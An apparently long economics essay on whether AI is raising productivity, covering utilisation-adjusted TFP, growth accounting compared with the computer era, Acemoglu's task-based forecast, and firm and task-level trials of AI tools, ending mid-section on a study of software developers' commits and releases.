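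### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

Strong demand can make an economy look more productive even when its technology has not improved. A restaurant that serves more customers on a busy night with the same cooks and ovens, for example, looks more productive in the statistics. Economists say utilisation rises when firms use their workers and equipment more intensively. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) presents a quarterly series that tries to remove this effect. The method calculates TFP by the usual subtraction, then deducts an estimate of the rise in utilisation.

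The most pessimistic figure in the debate comes from this series. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) contrasted 1.8% growth in headline labour productivity with growth of "just 0.2% year on year" in what he called a cleaner measure. He described both as labour productivity, but the series he linked to for the second is adjusted TFP, which also excludes the gains from giving workers more equipment. His 1.8% was an annualised rate for one quarter, while his 0.2% covered a full year. Labour productivity grew by 2.5% over that same year, according to the August figures. Much of the gap between 2.5% and 0.2% comes from the definition of TFP and is not evidence against the growth in output per hour.

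Utilisation-adjusted TFP has weakened since Frey wrote. Luck reports that it grew by 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, and the San Francisco Fed's update of 10 August shows a fall of 0.42% over the year to the second quarter. Ordinary TFP rose by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter, but the economists estimated that higher utilisation contributed about 1.5 points, more than the whole increase.

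A single year of adjusted TFP is a poor guide to changes in technology. It grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at an annual rate of 2.19% three quarters later, but American firms' knowledge of how to produce things can't have declined that quickly. The economists also have to estimate how hard people and machines work, since nobody records it directly, and any error in that estimate makes the adjusted TFP figure wrong too.

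Li uses the same data over a longer period, which makes them more informative. The rates are percentages a year for the business sector.

| | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for only 0.2 points of the increase. Capital investment and higher utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year to recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. During the computer boom, by contrast, adjusted TFP growth was 1.5 points higher than in the years that followed.

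Whether Solow's remark fits the present therefore depends on which measure he had in mind. Output per hour is growing at a healthy rate, so that measure shows no slowdown to explain. If he meant TFP, as Triplett believed, the remark fits much better, because AI is spreading quickly while the part of growth that economists associate with technology has hardly improved.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long spells of high and low productivity growth, with quarterly noise around each. Using data to the end of 2025, the model estimated the probability of being in a high-growth spell at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. The weak TFP figures published since then have probably lowered the TFP-based estimate.

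Abdelrahman and Foerster then gave the model only the data to 1997, by which time the computer boom had already begun. The signals were mixed then too. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity gave the more hopeful reading. They see this as grounds for cautious optimism. The result does show that the TFP signal can be weak when a boom has just started, but they chose an episode they knew had ended well. A fairer test would include false starts, such as the brief jump in productivity in 1992.

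### Britain, Germany and Australia

The executive survey covered four countries, but nearly all the productivity figures in the press coverage were American. Britain, Germany and Australia had no pickup comparable to the American one in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. From 2019 to 2024, output per hour grew by well under 1% a year in Britain and Germany. In Australia it rose sharply during the pandemic, then fell back most of the way. The British figures are especially uncertain because fewer people now answer the household survey used to estimate hours worked.

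These countries fit Solow's description better than the United States does, because a new technology is spreading in them while productivity hardly grows. Comparing them with the United States also gives a rough check on whether AI caused the American pickup, like the check Solow made when he mentioned Japan. British, German and Australian firms can buy the same chatbots as American ones, and their executives reported average gains from AI at least as large as those American executives reported. If using AI had added most of a percentage point to annual productivity growth in the United States, some sign of a similar effect should have appeared elsewhere.

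The check is rough because the countries differed in other ways. The loss of cheap Russian gas hurt German industry after 2022, and none of the three countries has an AI industry or data-centre construction on the American scale. American firms may also use AI more intensively than the survey could detect. Still, the comparison makes it more plausible that the explanation is specific to the United States, such as its wave of new businesses.

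### How large an effect would have to be

The gain executives attribute to AI so far comes to about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, quarterly growth in American output per hour ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% at annual rates. Its standard deviation was about 2 points, or twenty times the gain attributed to AI.

Averaging over many quarters reduces the noise, but slowly. If each quarter's deviation is independent of the last, the uncertainty in an average is 2 points divided by the square root of the number of quarters. After three years, or twelve quarters, it is still about 0.6 points. Statisticians usually want an effect to be at least twice the uncertainty before they take it seriously:

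2 × (2 ÷ √n) = 0.1, so n = 1,600 quarters

By this calculation, it would take 400 years of data to detect the effect. That is too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that quarters are independent, when a strong quarter is often followed by a weaker one. But even if the true noise were only a third as large, it would take more than 40 years. For the gain of 0.75 points a year that American executives expect over the next three years, the original calculation gives about seven years, so their forecast could come true without economists being sure of it by 2029.

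Revisions add to the problem. The table shows how much some recent figures for nonfarm business changed within a year. The earliest figure, for the year to the third quarter of 2025, comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' January release.

| Period | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Year to third quarter of 2025 | 1.9% (January 2026) | 2.5% (August 2026) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, annual rate | 2.8% (March 2026) | 1.6% (August 2026) |
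| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% (August 2026) | 2.1% (December 2026) |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% (November 2026) | 4.9% (December 2026) |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% (November 2026) | 2.4% (December 2026) |

The first of these changes came largely from the payroll correction that Brynjolfsson had noticed. Statisticians found that Americans had worked fewer hours than previously estimated and left the output figure unchanged, so measured productivity rose. The last change took about a month and was three times as large as the annual effect that executives report.

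Even perfect data on output and hours would not show how much of the growth came from AI. Soto and colleagues list several ways its contribution can be recorded under another heading. When a bank uses AI to process loans, the gain appears in banking, not in the industry that made the software. In services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue, a firm that passes savings on as lower prices can appear to produce less. Statisticians may also credit a gain to investment when it belongs in total factor productivity, or the reverse.

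A change in productivity too small to see in the statistics can still have a large effect on a government's budget. According to Luck, the Congressional Budget Office began to assume in its main forecast in February 2026 that AI would raise productivity. The office estimates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth shifts federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years.

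## Growth accounting for computers and for AI

Growth accounting calculates how much growth a technology should bring, based on what firms spend on it. Economists can use it to estimate effects too small to find in quarterly productivity figures. In the 1990s they used it to give the simplest explanation of Solow's paradox, that firms did not yet own enough computers to make a visible difference.

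### The growth accounting equation

Rearranging the equation that statisticians use to find TFP growth, and giving computers a term of their own, produces:

output growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + TFP growth

Each g is the yearly growth of an input and each s is that input's share of total costs, where 1 stands for computers, 2 for all other capital and 3 for labour. Each input contributes its growth multiplied by its share of costs, and TFP growth is the rest of output growth. An input that makes up 1% of costs and grows by 20% a year adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points to output growth.

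Growth accounting uses an input's share of costs to estimate how much more a firm would produce with more of that input, which nobody can observe directly. A firm that got more output from its last dollar spent on computers than from its last dollar spent on wages would buy more computers until the two were equal. If firms behave this way, an input that makes up 1% of costs adds about 0.01% to output when it grows by 1%.

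### Too few computers

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, applied this arithmetic to Solow's puzzle. They found that computing equipment made up 2.0% of the capital stock in 1993 and earned 0.9% of income. It added 0.09 percentage points a year to output growth in the 1970s and 0.21 points from 1980 to 1992, when output grew by 2.27% a year. Triplett compares these results with those of Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who put the contribution at 0.12 to 0.15 points a year between 1979 and 1996. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted land and consumers' durable goods as capital, so computers made up only 0.5% of their capital stock.

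Computers make up a larger share of a firm's costs than these stock figures suggest, because they lose value quickly. Growth accounting treats a machine's annual cost as roughly what it would take to rent it for a year. Oliner and Sichel's later paper, *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), estimated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn a net return of about 4%, plus 30% for depreciation and 34% for the falling price of computing. A $2,000 computer therefore had to bring in $1,360 in a year to be worth buying. Even at that rate, computer hardware accounted for only 1.4% of income in American nonfarm business in the early 1990s. The stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year, so it contributed 0.014 × 17, or about a quarter of a percentage point, to annual growth.

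Oliner and Sichel's estimate for hardware left out the software and people needed to run it. Including both raised the contribution to growth to 0.40 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1993. Some studies of firms also suggested that computers earned far higher returns than other equipment. Allowing for such returns raised the contribution of hardware alone to between 0.3 and 0.4 points. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel wrote that there had been no real puzzle and that people had held "unrealistic expectations".

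Triplett cautioned that this explains why output did not grow faster, but not why TFP grew so slowly, since buying more computers because their price has fallen does not by itself raise TFP. Jorgenson accepted this and concluded that the computer's economic effect was not really a matter of productivity. Oliner and Sichel admitted that their method left the 1970s slowdown unexplained, as a "mysterious" drop in TFP growth.

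The argument from size was also bound to weaken as the computer sector grew. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998), the sector, including software, grew by more than 26% a year from 1982 to 1996, about ten times as fast as the whole economy.

### Computers in the revival after 1995

Using the same equation, Oliner and Sichel estimated that hardware added about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth from 1996 to 1999, up from a quarter of a point. With software and communication equipment included, the contribution rose from about half a point to 1.1 points.

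They then broke down the rise in labour productivity growth from the first half of the 1990s to the second, which was about one percentage point. Firms' growing use of information technology accounted for almost half a point, and more efficient production of computers and their chips for another quarter of a point. Other kinds of capital contributed less than 0.05 points. The rest came mainly from faster TFP growth elsewhere in the economy.

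Computer production matters separately because gains in its efficiency raise TFP directly. Oliner and Sichel inferred those gains from prices. Chip prices were falling steeply while the prices of chipmakers' inputs were not, so chipmakers must have been using far fewer inputs per chip. By this method, the makers of computers and their chips accounted for nearly two-fifths of TFP growth in nonfarm business, although they produced only a tiny share of its output.

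Other economists who studied the same boom disagreed widely about the contribution of hardware:

- Karl Whelan put it at more than 0.8 points a year from 1996 to 1998. He assumed that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it, which makes the stock in use about a third larger.
- Jorgenson and Stiroh put it at 0.36 points for the same years. They used a broader measure of output, which included the value of living in one's own home, and assumed that new machines take a year to become productive.
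- Michael Kiley found that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, because installing them disrupted firms' work. He expected a gain of about half a point a year once the investment boom ended.

Robert Gordon agreed with Oliner and Sichel about computer production. His figures imply that computer manufacturing added 0.3 points to the acceleration, because its share of output rose from 0.9% to 1.5% and its productivity growth rose from 25% to 35% a year. But he attributed much of the rest to the business cycle and better price measurement, and none to the firms that used computers.

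These economists all had much the same data but differed mainly over what to assume about returns, delays and the business cycle, and growth accounting cannot settle those questions. Oliner and Sichel's method assumes that each computer earned enough to justify its cost, whether or not it did. A company that wasted its computer budget would still raise the estimated contribution of computers to growth, and its poor results would lower TFP.

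According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, most economists agreed by the early 2000s that computer production was the main source of TFP growth in the boom, and that making and investing in information technology accounted for more than a quarter of economic growth. They found little evidence that computers raised TFP in the industries that used them. On this account, most users gained by buying more computers as prices fell.

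### How large AI's share of costs is

The same calculation for AI needs an estimate of what AI costs each year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how many hours AI chips in American data centres ran and valued those hours at rental prices. The total was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The last figure is about 0.7% of American GDP, close to computing equipment's 0.9% share of income in 1993. AI reached that size about three years after ChatGPT's release, while computers took four decades from the first commercial machines.

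AI computing is also growing much faster than computers did. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that physical computing capacity grew by 214% in 2025. For changes this large, economists use logarithmic growth rates, which turn 214% into 114%. The average cost share over 2024 and 2025 was about 0.5%, so AI's contribution to output growth in 2025 would be:

0.005 × 114 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half of the computing goes into training models and running experiments, which is investment in future AI. Counting only the half that answers users' requests leaves about 0.3 points for 2025 and a little over 0.1 points for 2024.

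These estimates are rough, and probably too high. The rental prices include data-centre owners' profits, so they exceed the normal return that growth accounting assumes, and some of the users are consumers or foreign companies. Still, 0.3 points is slightly more than computers contributed in the 1980s, and about the annual rate that executives' answers imply if most of the gain they reported came in 2025. Growth accounting would predict a small effect so far from the amount of AI in use, so a small effect needs no special explanation. Another year of growth like 2025 would raise the figure to about 0.7 points, which would be hard to reconcile with executives still reporting no effect.

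The price of AI at a given level of performance on standard tests has fallen by about 94% a year. Counting improvements in the models as well as the chips, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real output of AI services grew roughly 39-fold a year. Using that growth rate would raise the contribution for 2025 to about 0.9 points. Korinek and McKelvey warn that better test scores may not bring matching economic value. Any value that users received beyond what they paid should raise adjusted TFP, so its weak growth suggests that better scores have not brought matching value so far.

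The official growth accounts show no contribution from AI hardware yet. The table uses the accounts that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) published in April, and its figures are percentage points of annual output growth for the whole economy.

| | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Communication equipment | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
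| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Other capital | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Hardware's contribution fell by two-thirds as AI arrived, while software and research contributed more. The accounts mostly miss the data-centre boom because they end in 2024 and count only equipment already in use. They may also miss some AI servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) suggests that statisticians may be recording some of these servers as parts and materials instead of as capital.

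### Investment compared with the computer era

AI's share of new investment is much larger than its share of capital in use. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, compared the current boom with that of the 1990s. According to PeerLabs (2026), they found that investment in AI-related categories added 0.97 percentage points to American GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, while investment in information technology added 0.81 points in 2000. Neither figure subtracts imports, and the AI-related categories include software and computers that have nothing to do with AI.

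Carpinelli and colleagues put technology investment at about 4% of GDP. Large technology companies invested $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The Canadian bank BMO reports that six of them planned to spend over $800 billion in 2026, about 2.5% of American GDP. Part of that money goes abroad, and not all of it pays for AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses.

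These companies invested about $520 billion from the start of 2024 to September 2025. Even if all of it had bought AI equipment in the United States, that equipment would be less than 1% of the country's capital stock. Computers made up between 0.5% and 2.0% of the capital stock in 1993, depending on what counts as capital. AI investment therefore looks like computer investment at the peak of the boom in 2000, while the stock of AI equipment is closer to that of computers in the early 1990s. In 1987, firms were adding computers steadily over many years. AI companies are trying to build a comparable stock in three or four years, so a shortage of equipment should stop explaining the lack of productivity gains much sooner than it did for computers.

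### How data centres raise GDP before users gain

GDP adds up spending on consumption, investment, government and exports, then subtracts imports. A new data centre counts as investment as soon as a company builds and equips it. In an example from Carpinelli and colleagues, installing a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, roughly two-thirds for the rack itself and the rest for the building, power and cooling. If the rack comes from Mexico, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so American GDP rises by $1.5 million.

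Subtracting imported equipment greatly reduces estimates of how much AI investment contributed to GDP growth. Furman and the Richmond Fed attributed roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment, but that figure includes imports. Carpinelli and colleagues found that subtracting technology imports cut the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to about 0.3 points. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 points in the third. Over the nine months it averaged about a fifth of GDP growth, and American consumer spending contributed much more.

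According to Axios, Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment was equal to half of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter, but that figure again does not subtract imports. Soto and colleagues warn that any import correction is approximate because the accounts do not separate the computers that firms import as investment from those that consumers buy. They have to estimate the split from broader categories of trade.

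Once a data centre is running, it also adds to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues report that the same rack rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million to operate. When a consumer pays for a chatbot, a foreign company rents the chips or an American laboratory uses them to train a model, the sale adds directly to GDP. Data centres need few workers, so output per hour rises too. This can happen even if the AI's users produce no more than before. In growth accounting, the gain would count as a contribution from capital. That would fit the recent rise in labour productivity without much rise in TFP, although AI is only one possible explanation.

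Sales to other American businesses do not raise GDP by themselves. If an insurer spends $1 million on AI services and sells no more insurance than before, the data centre's value added rises by $1 million and the insurer's falls by $1 million. GDP rises only if the insurer produces more or frees up people and equipment that produce something elsewhere. The share of AI output that goes to such buyers is unknown. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes directly to final users, while Korinek and McKelvey write that most of it is an input to other production and so is not counted in the total. If Korinek and McKelvey are right, most of AI's eventual effect on GDP depends on its business users becoming more productive.

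### Acemoglu's ten-year forecast

Daron Acemoglu used the same principle to forecast how much AI would help its users. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth theory. If a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each. *AI Economics* (2026) splits the calculation into four factors:

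TFP gain = tasks AI could do × share worth automating × labour's share of cost × saving in labour cost per task

Acemoglu took the first factor from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up. These made up about 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by wages. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments with AI assistants suggested an average saving in labour cost of 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4%. Multiplying this saving by the 4.6% share of tasks gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

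Acemoglu thought even this was too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge, such as writing short business documents. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success, so AI should save less on them. Allowing for this lowered the forecast to about 0.53%, which *Fortune* and others quote as 0.5%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) cites slightly higher figures from an early draft, 0.71% and 0.55%, and points out that they are totals for the decade. The annual gain is about 0.07 points, smaller than the effect that executives already report.

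The 23% is the weakest of his inputs. It comes from a study of when it would be profitable for a company to build a computer vision system for tasks such as checking the quality of food in a bakery. Building a custom vision system costs far more than subscribing to a language model that millions of others also use. The 27% is the saving from giving workers an assistant, so it would be too low for tasks that AI can complete alone.

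### Why other forecasts are higher

In 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year for ten years. That compounds to about 16%, roughly 24 times Acemoglu's figure. They estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks, more than five times his 4.6%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice of measure, because labour productivity rises by more than TFP when firms invest in more equipment. If that accounts for a factor of about 1.7, the saving on each task would have to be about two and a half times what Acemoglu assumed, or about 70% of the task's labour cost. The Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to take over tasks and workers to spend the time saved on other productive work.

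The ten years in the Goldman Sachs forecast also begin only after AI has spread widely, while Acemoglu's began in 2024. Low productivity growth from AI before it has spread widely would not contradict the Goldman Sachs forecast, which makes that forecast hard to test.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe and estimated a gain of 1.1% over five years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year, three times his annual rate. They let the incentive to adopt AI vary with wages, so the estimated gains were larger in richer countries, where labour is expensive. They also estimated that rules on occupations, data privacy and AI safety could reduce the gain by more than 30%. Since the formula is the same, their estimate differs from Acemoglu's because of the inputs, especially how many tasks firms will find it worthwhile to hand to AI.

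The table shows how much the inputs matter. The first row uses Acemoglu's figures. Each later row changes one more input and keeps the earlier changes.

| | Tasks AI could do | Share worth automating | Saving in total cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI pays for every task it could do | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The saving per task doubles | 20% | 100% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
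| AI can do twice as many tasks | 40% | 100% | 28.8% | 11.5% |

The last row comes to about 1.1 points a year, more than the fastest recent estimates of the gain from computer use. Each change is large, but AI systems have improved a lot since Acemoglu chose his inputs. He relied on evidence about chatbots that helped people with short tasks, while AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own. Soto and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every several months. They add that firms have to connect agents to their own systems, which can be expensive and is hard to measure.

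Bick and colleagues estimated from workers' reports of time saved that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by 1.3% by mid-2025. That already exceeds Acemoglu's upper limit for the whole decade, which is about 1.1% when converted to the same measure. American executives report a much smaller gain so far, but they expect 2.25% over the next three years, twice what Acemoglu's formula gives for ten years.

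BMO reported in 2026 that most private-sector estimates of generative AI's effect on labour productivity were between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. This range is above Acemoglu's estimate and well below Goldman Sachs's. A gain of this size would be comparable to what computers contributed in the 1980s, when Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

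### What a task-based forecast leaves out

In Acemoglu's formula, AI's effect is a one-time saving on tasks that people already do. Jones and Tonetti, in their work on automation, show why later improvements in the machines matter more. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

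For AI, cheaper computing alone would not add much to this gain. If a chatbot already costs a few cents for work that takes a clerk an hour, cutting its price by another 94% saves at most a few more cents. The larger gains have to come from AI doing tasks that people still do, or doing them better. The size of those gains depends on how capable the models are and on whether the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the work.

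The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu also excludes AI's effect on research, which could permanently raise productivity growth, whereas savings on existing tasks raise only the level of productivity. The essay argues that productivity growth might double if scientists could rely more on computing. That estimate is speculative, but AI has begun to contribute to research. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the use of AI to study proteins and to write code for AI research itself. A mathematical proof has no direct effect on output per hour, and new drugs and materials take years to reach the market. Growth accounting would record most of the gains from such discoveries as TFP, and only after firms had put them to use.

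## Studies of tasks, firms and industries

Growth accounting assumes that the returns on computers just cover their cost. Data on individual firms, unlike national statistics, let economists test this by comparing firms that have many computers with firms that have few during the same recessions and oil shocks.

### What firms gained from computers

Early studies of whole sectors found little benefit from computers. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite Stephen Roach's work on American services, where computer investment per white-collar worker rose several hundred percent between 1977 and 1989 with no discernible rise in measured output per worker.

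Studies of individual firms gave a different answer. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on more than 300 large firms from 1988 to 1992 to estimate how output varied with computers, other capital and labour. The estimate for computers is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the stock of computers grows by 1%. Multiplying it by the ratio of output to computers gives the return on a dollar:

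extra output per dollar of computers = elasticity × output ÷ stock of computers

For example, if a firm produces $1 billion a year with $15 million of computers and the elasticity is 0.009, each dollar of computers adds 60 cents of output a year. Most estimates from such studies were above 60 cents, while owning a dollar's worth of computers cost about 42 cents a year in depreciation, falling prices and financing.

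The surplus depends on that cost estimate. Oliner and Sichel later put the annual cost of a personal computer in 1997 at 68 cents per dollar, which would have more than offset a return of 60 cents. But prices were falling unusually fast by then, and mainframes kept their value better than personal computers.

Even a real surplus of 18 cents would have been too small to see in national statistics. It is close to the 20% return in Brynjolfsson's earlier example, which came to 0.06% a year for the whole economy. Firm data can also capture some of the improvements in quality and variety that national statistics tend to overlook, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt noted in *Paradox Lost?*. A firm that offers such improvements can win customers and record higher sales, although some of those customers come from its rivals.

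Successful firms may simply buy more computers. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found that factories with advanced technology were more productive, but that they had commonly been more productive before installing it. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt allowed for lasting differences between firms, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half. They attributed the drop to slow-changing ways of organising work, though good management in general would also produce it. Other statistical corrections for reverse causation usually raised the estimate, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that computer use and productivity influenced each other.

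Their case for reorganisation rests partly on a survey of about 400 large firms. Those with more computers gave more authority to individuals and teams and employed more skilled people. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

They also describe a medical products manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, that bought flexible computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of goods. Its workers kept avoiding changeovers between products, as they had with the old machines, and half-finished goods piled up. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young employees chosen for the purpose. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

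### Computers across industries

Comparing industries removes one weakness of firm studies. If an online bookseller takes customers from a bookshop, the gain and the loss both fall within retailing and largely cancel out. In *Investing in Information Technology* (2001), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Stiroh compared the productivity of American industries before and after 1995. He called an industry IT-intensive if information technology's share of its capital stock in 1995 was above the median of 3.8%. The rates below are annual growth in output per full-time worker, weighted by employment.

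| | Producers of information technology | IT-intensive industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of industries | 2 | 26 | 29 |
| Growth, 1987–95 | 8.24% | 1.24% | 0.98% |
| Growth, 1995–99 | 11.90% | 2.61% | 1.11% |
| Change (points) | 3.66 | 1.37 | 0.13 |

Gordon had credited none of the revival to the firms that used computers. Stiroh's comparison of industries is evidence against this view, since productivity growth more than doubled in those that used computers heavily and barely changed in the rest. Stiroh classified industries by the equipment they already had in 1995, so their later success could not have caused the purchases. He accepted that strong demand had helped, but noted that it could explain the whole pattern only if it had favoured exactly the industries with the most computers. His figures are less reliable for finance, where some of the largest gains may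 come from the way statisticians measure output.

Acemoglu and colleagues challenged this account in 2014 with a longer series for manufacturing, from 1980 to 2009. They measured each industry's computer use by the share of its investment spent on computers, then tracked real shipments per worker. Across all 387 industries, shipments per worker in an industry one standard deviation above average in computer use rose about 10% per decade relative to the average industry. Almost all of this gain came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359, the advantage peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s, faded after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

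They also tried a measure based on how many of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, factories used in 1988 and 1993. By this measure, heavy users did pull ahead in the 1980s and 1990s but stopped gaining after 1999.

Acemoglu and colleagues also looked at output and employment separately. They found that, from the 1990s, shipments from the industries that used computers most fell relative to those of other manufacturers, and employment fell faster still. This was surprising because those industries should have sold more if computers had made production cheaper. A rise in output per worker is weak evidence of a technological revolution when both output and employment are falling. If an industry's output falls by 10% and its workforce by 15%, for example, its output per worker rises by 6%.

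Acemoglu and colleagues could not find a simple explanation. Revenue could be lower because customers buy little more when prices fall, and the measured volume of goods could be lower because improvements in quality go unmeasured, but neither reason explains both. Competition from imports is another possible explanation, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of computers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Stiroh's period ends in 1999, when heavy computer users in manufacturing had their greatest advantage. His heavy users also included wholesalers, telephone companies and law firms, but Acemoglu and colleagues left out those industries. Computers may have raised productivity more in those businesses than in factories. Still, the manufacturing results weaken any claim that the gains from using computers were broad and lasting.

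### Early trials of AI on single tasks

Researchers can test AI more directly than economists could test computers, by giving it to some workers and not to others. The best-known results come from studies of models that are now several generations old.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Because it did so in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% for novices. The most skilled agents gained very little.

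Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then at MIT, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and received grades about 18% higher, and the weakest writers gained most.

Rogelberg wrote in *Fortune* that MIT researchers had found a gain of "nearly 40%" in 2023. That could refer to Noy and Zhang, but the wording closely follows an MIT article about a different experiment, Somers's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*. Somers put the improvement from AI at "nearly 40% compared with workers who don't use it", summarising a trial at Boston Consulting Group by a team from several universities, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard.

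The published paper on that trial, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, covers 758 consultants. About half of them worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and instructions on how to use it. Graders scored their answers from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and instructions, gains of about 30% and 34%. Somers's figures of 38% and 42.5% came from an earlier version of the paper. The consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

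*Fortune*'s figure is therefore a rise in graders' marks, not in output per hour. The consultants also did not have to sell the shoe. They all had to stay until the time was up, so the experiment could not show how they would use the time they saved.

The other consultants advised an imaginary company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had only AI and 60% of those who had both AI and instructions. Graders nevertheless found the memos written with AI more coherent, which would have made the mistakes harder for a manager to spot.

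### Software, from writing code to releasing it

Programming has produced the most evidence and the most contradictory results since then. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, people with the tool finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster. Later trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company covered 4,867 developers and found an average gain of 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers accounted for most of that gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

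In 2025 METR reported that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The sixteen developers listed tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, so other estimates based on what users say, including those of executives, may also be wrong.

METR began a larger trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By then the tools had become so useful that the trial's design no longer worked. Some developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and this removed some of the largest gains from the data. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, many were also running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured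 how much they got done. METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

The slowdown finding therefore applies to experts using early-2025 tools. A newer study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), has a more lasting lesson because it follows the work after the code is written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted each kind of tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and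 releases by 30%.

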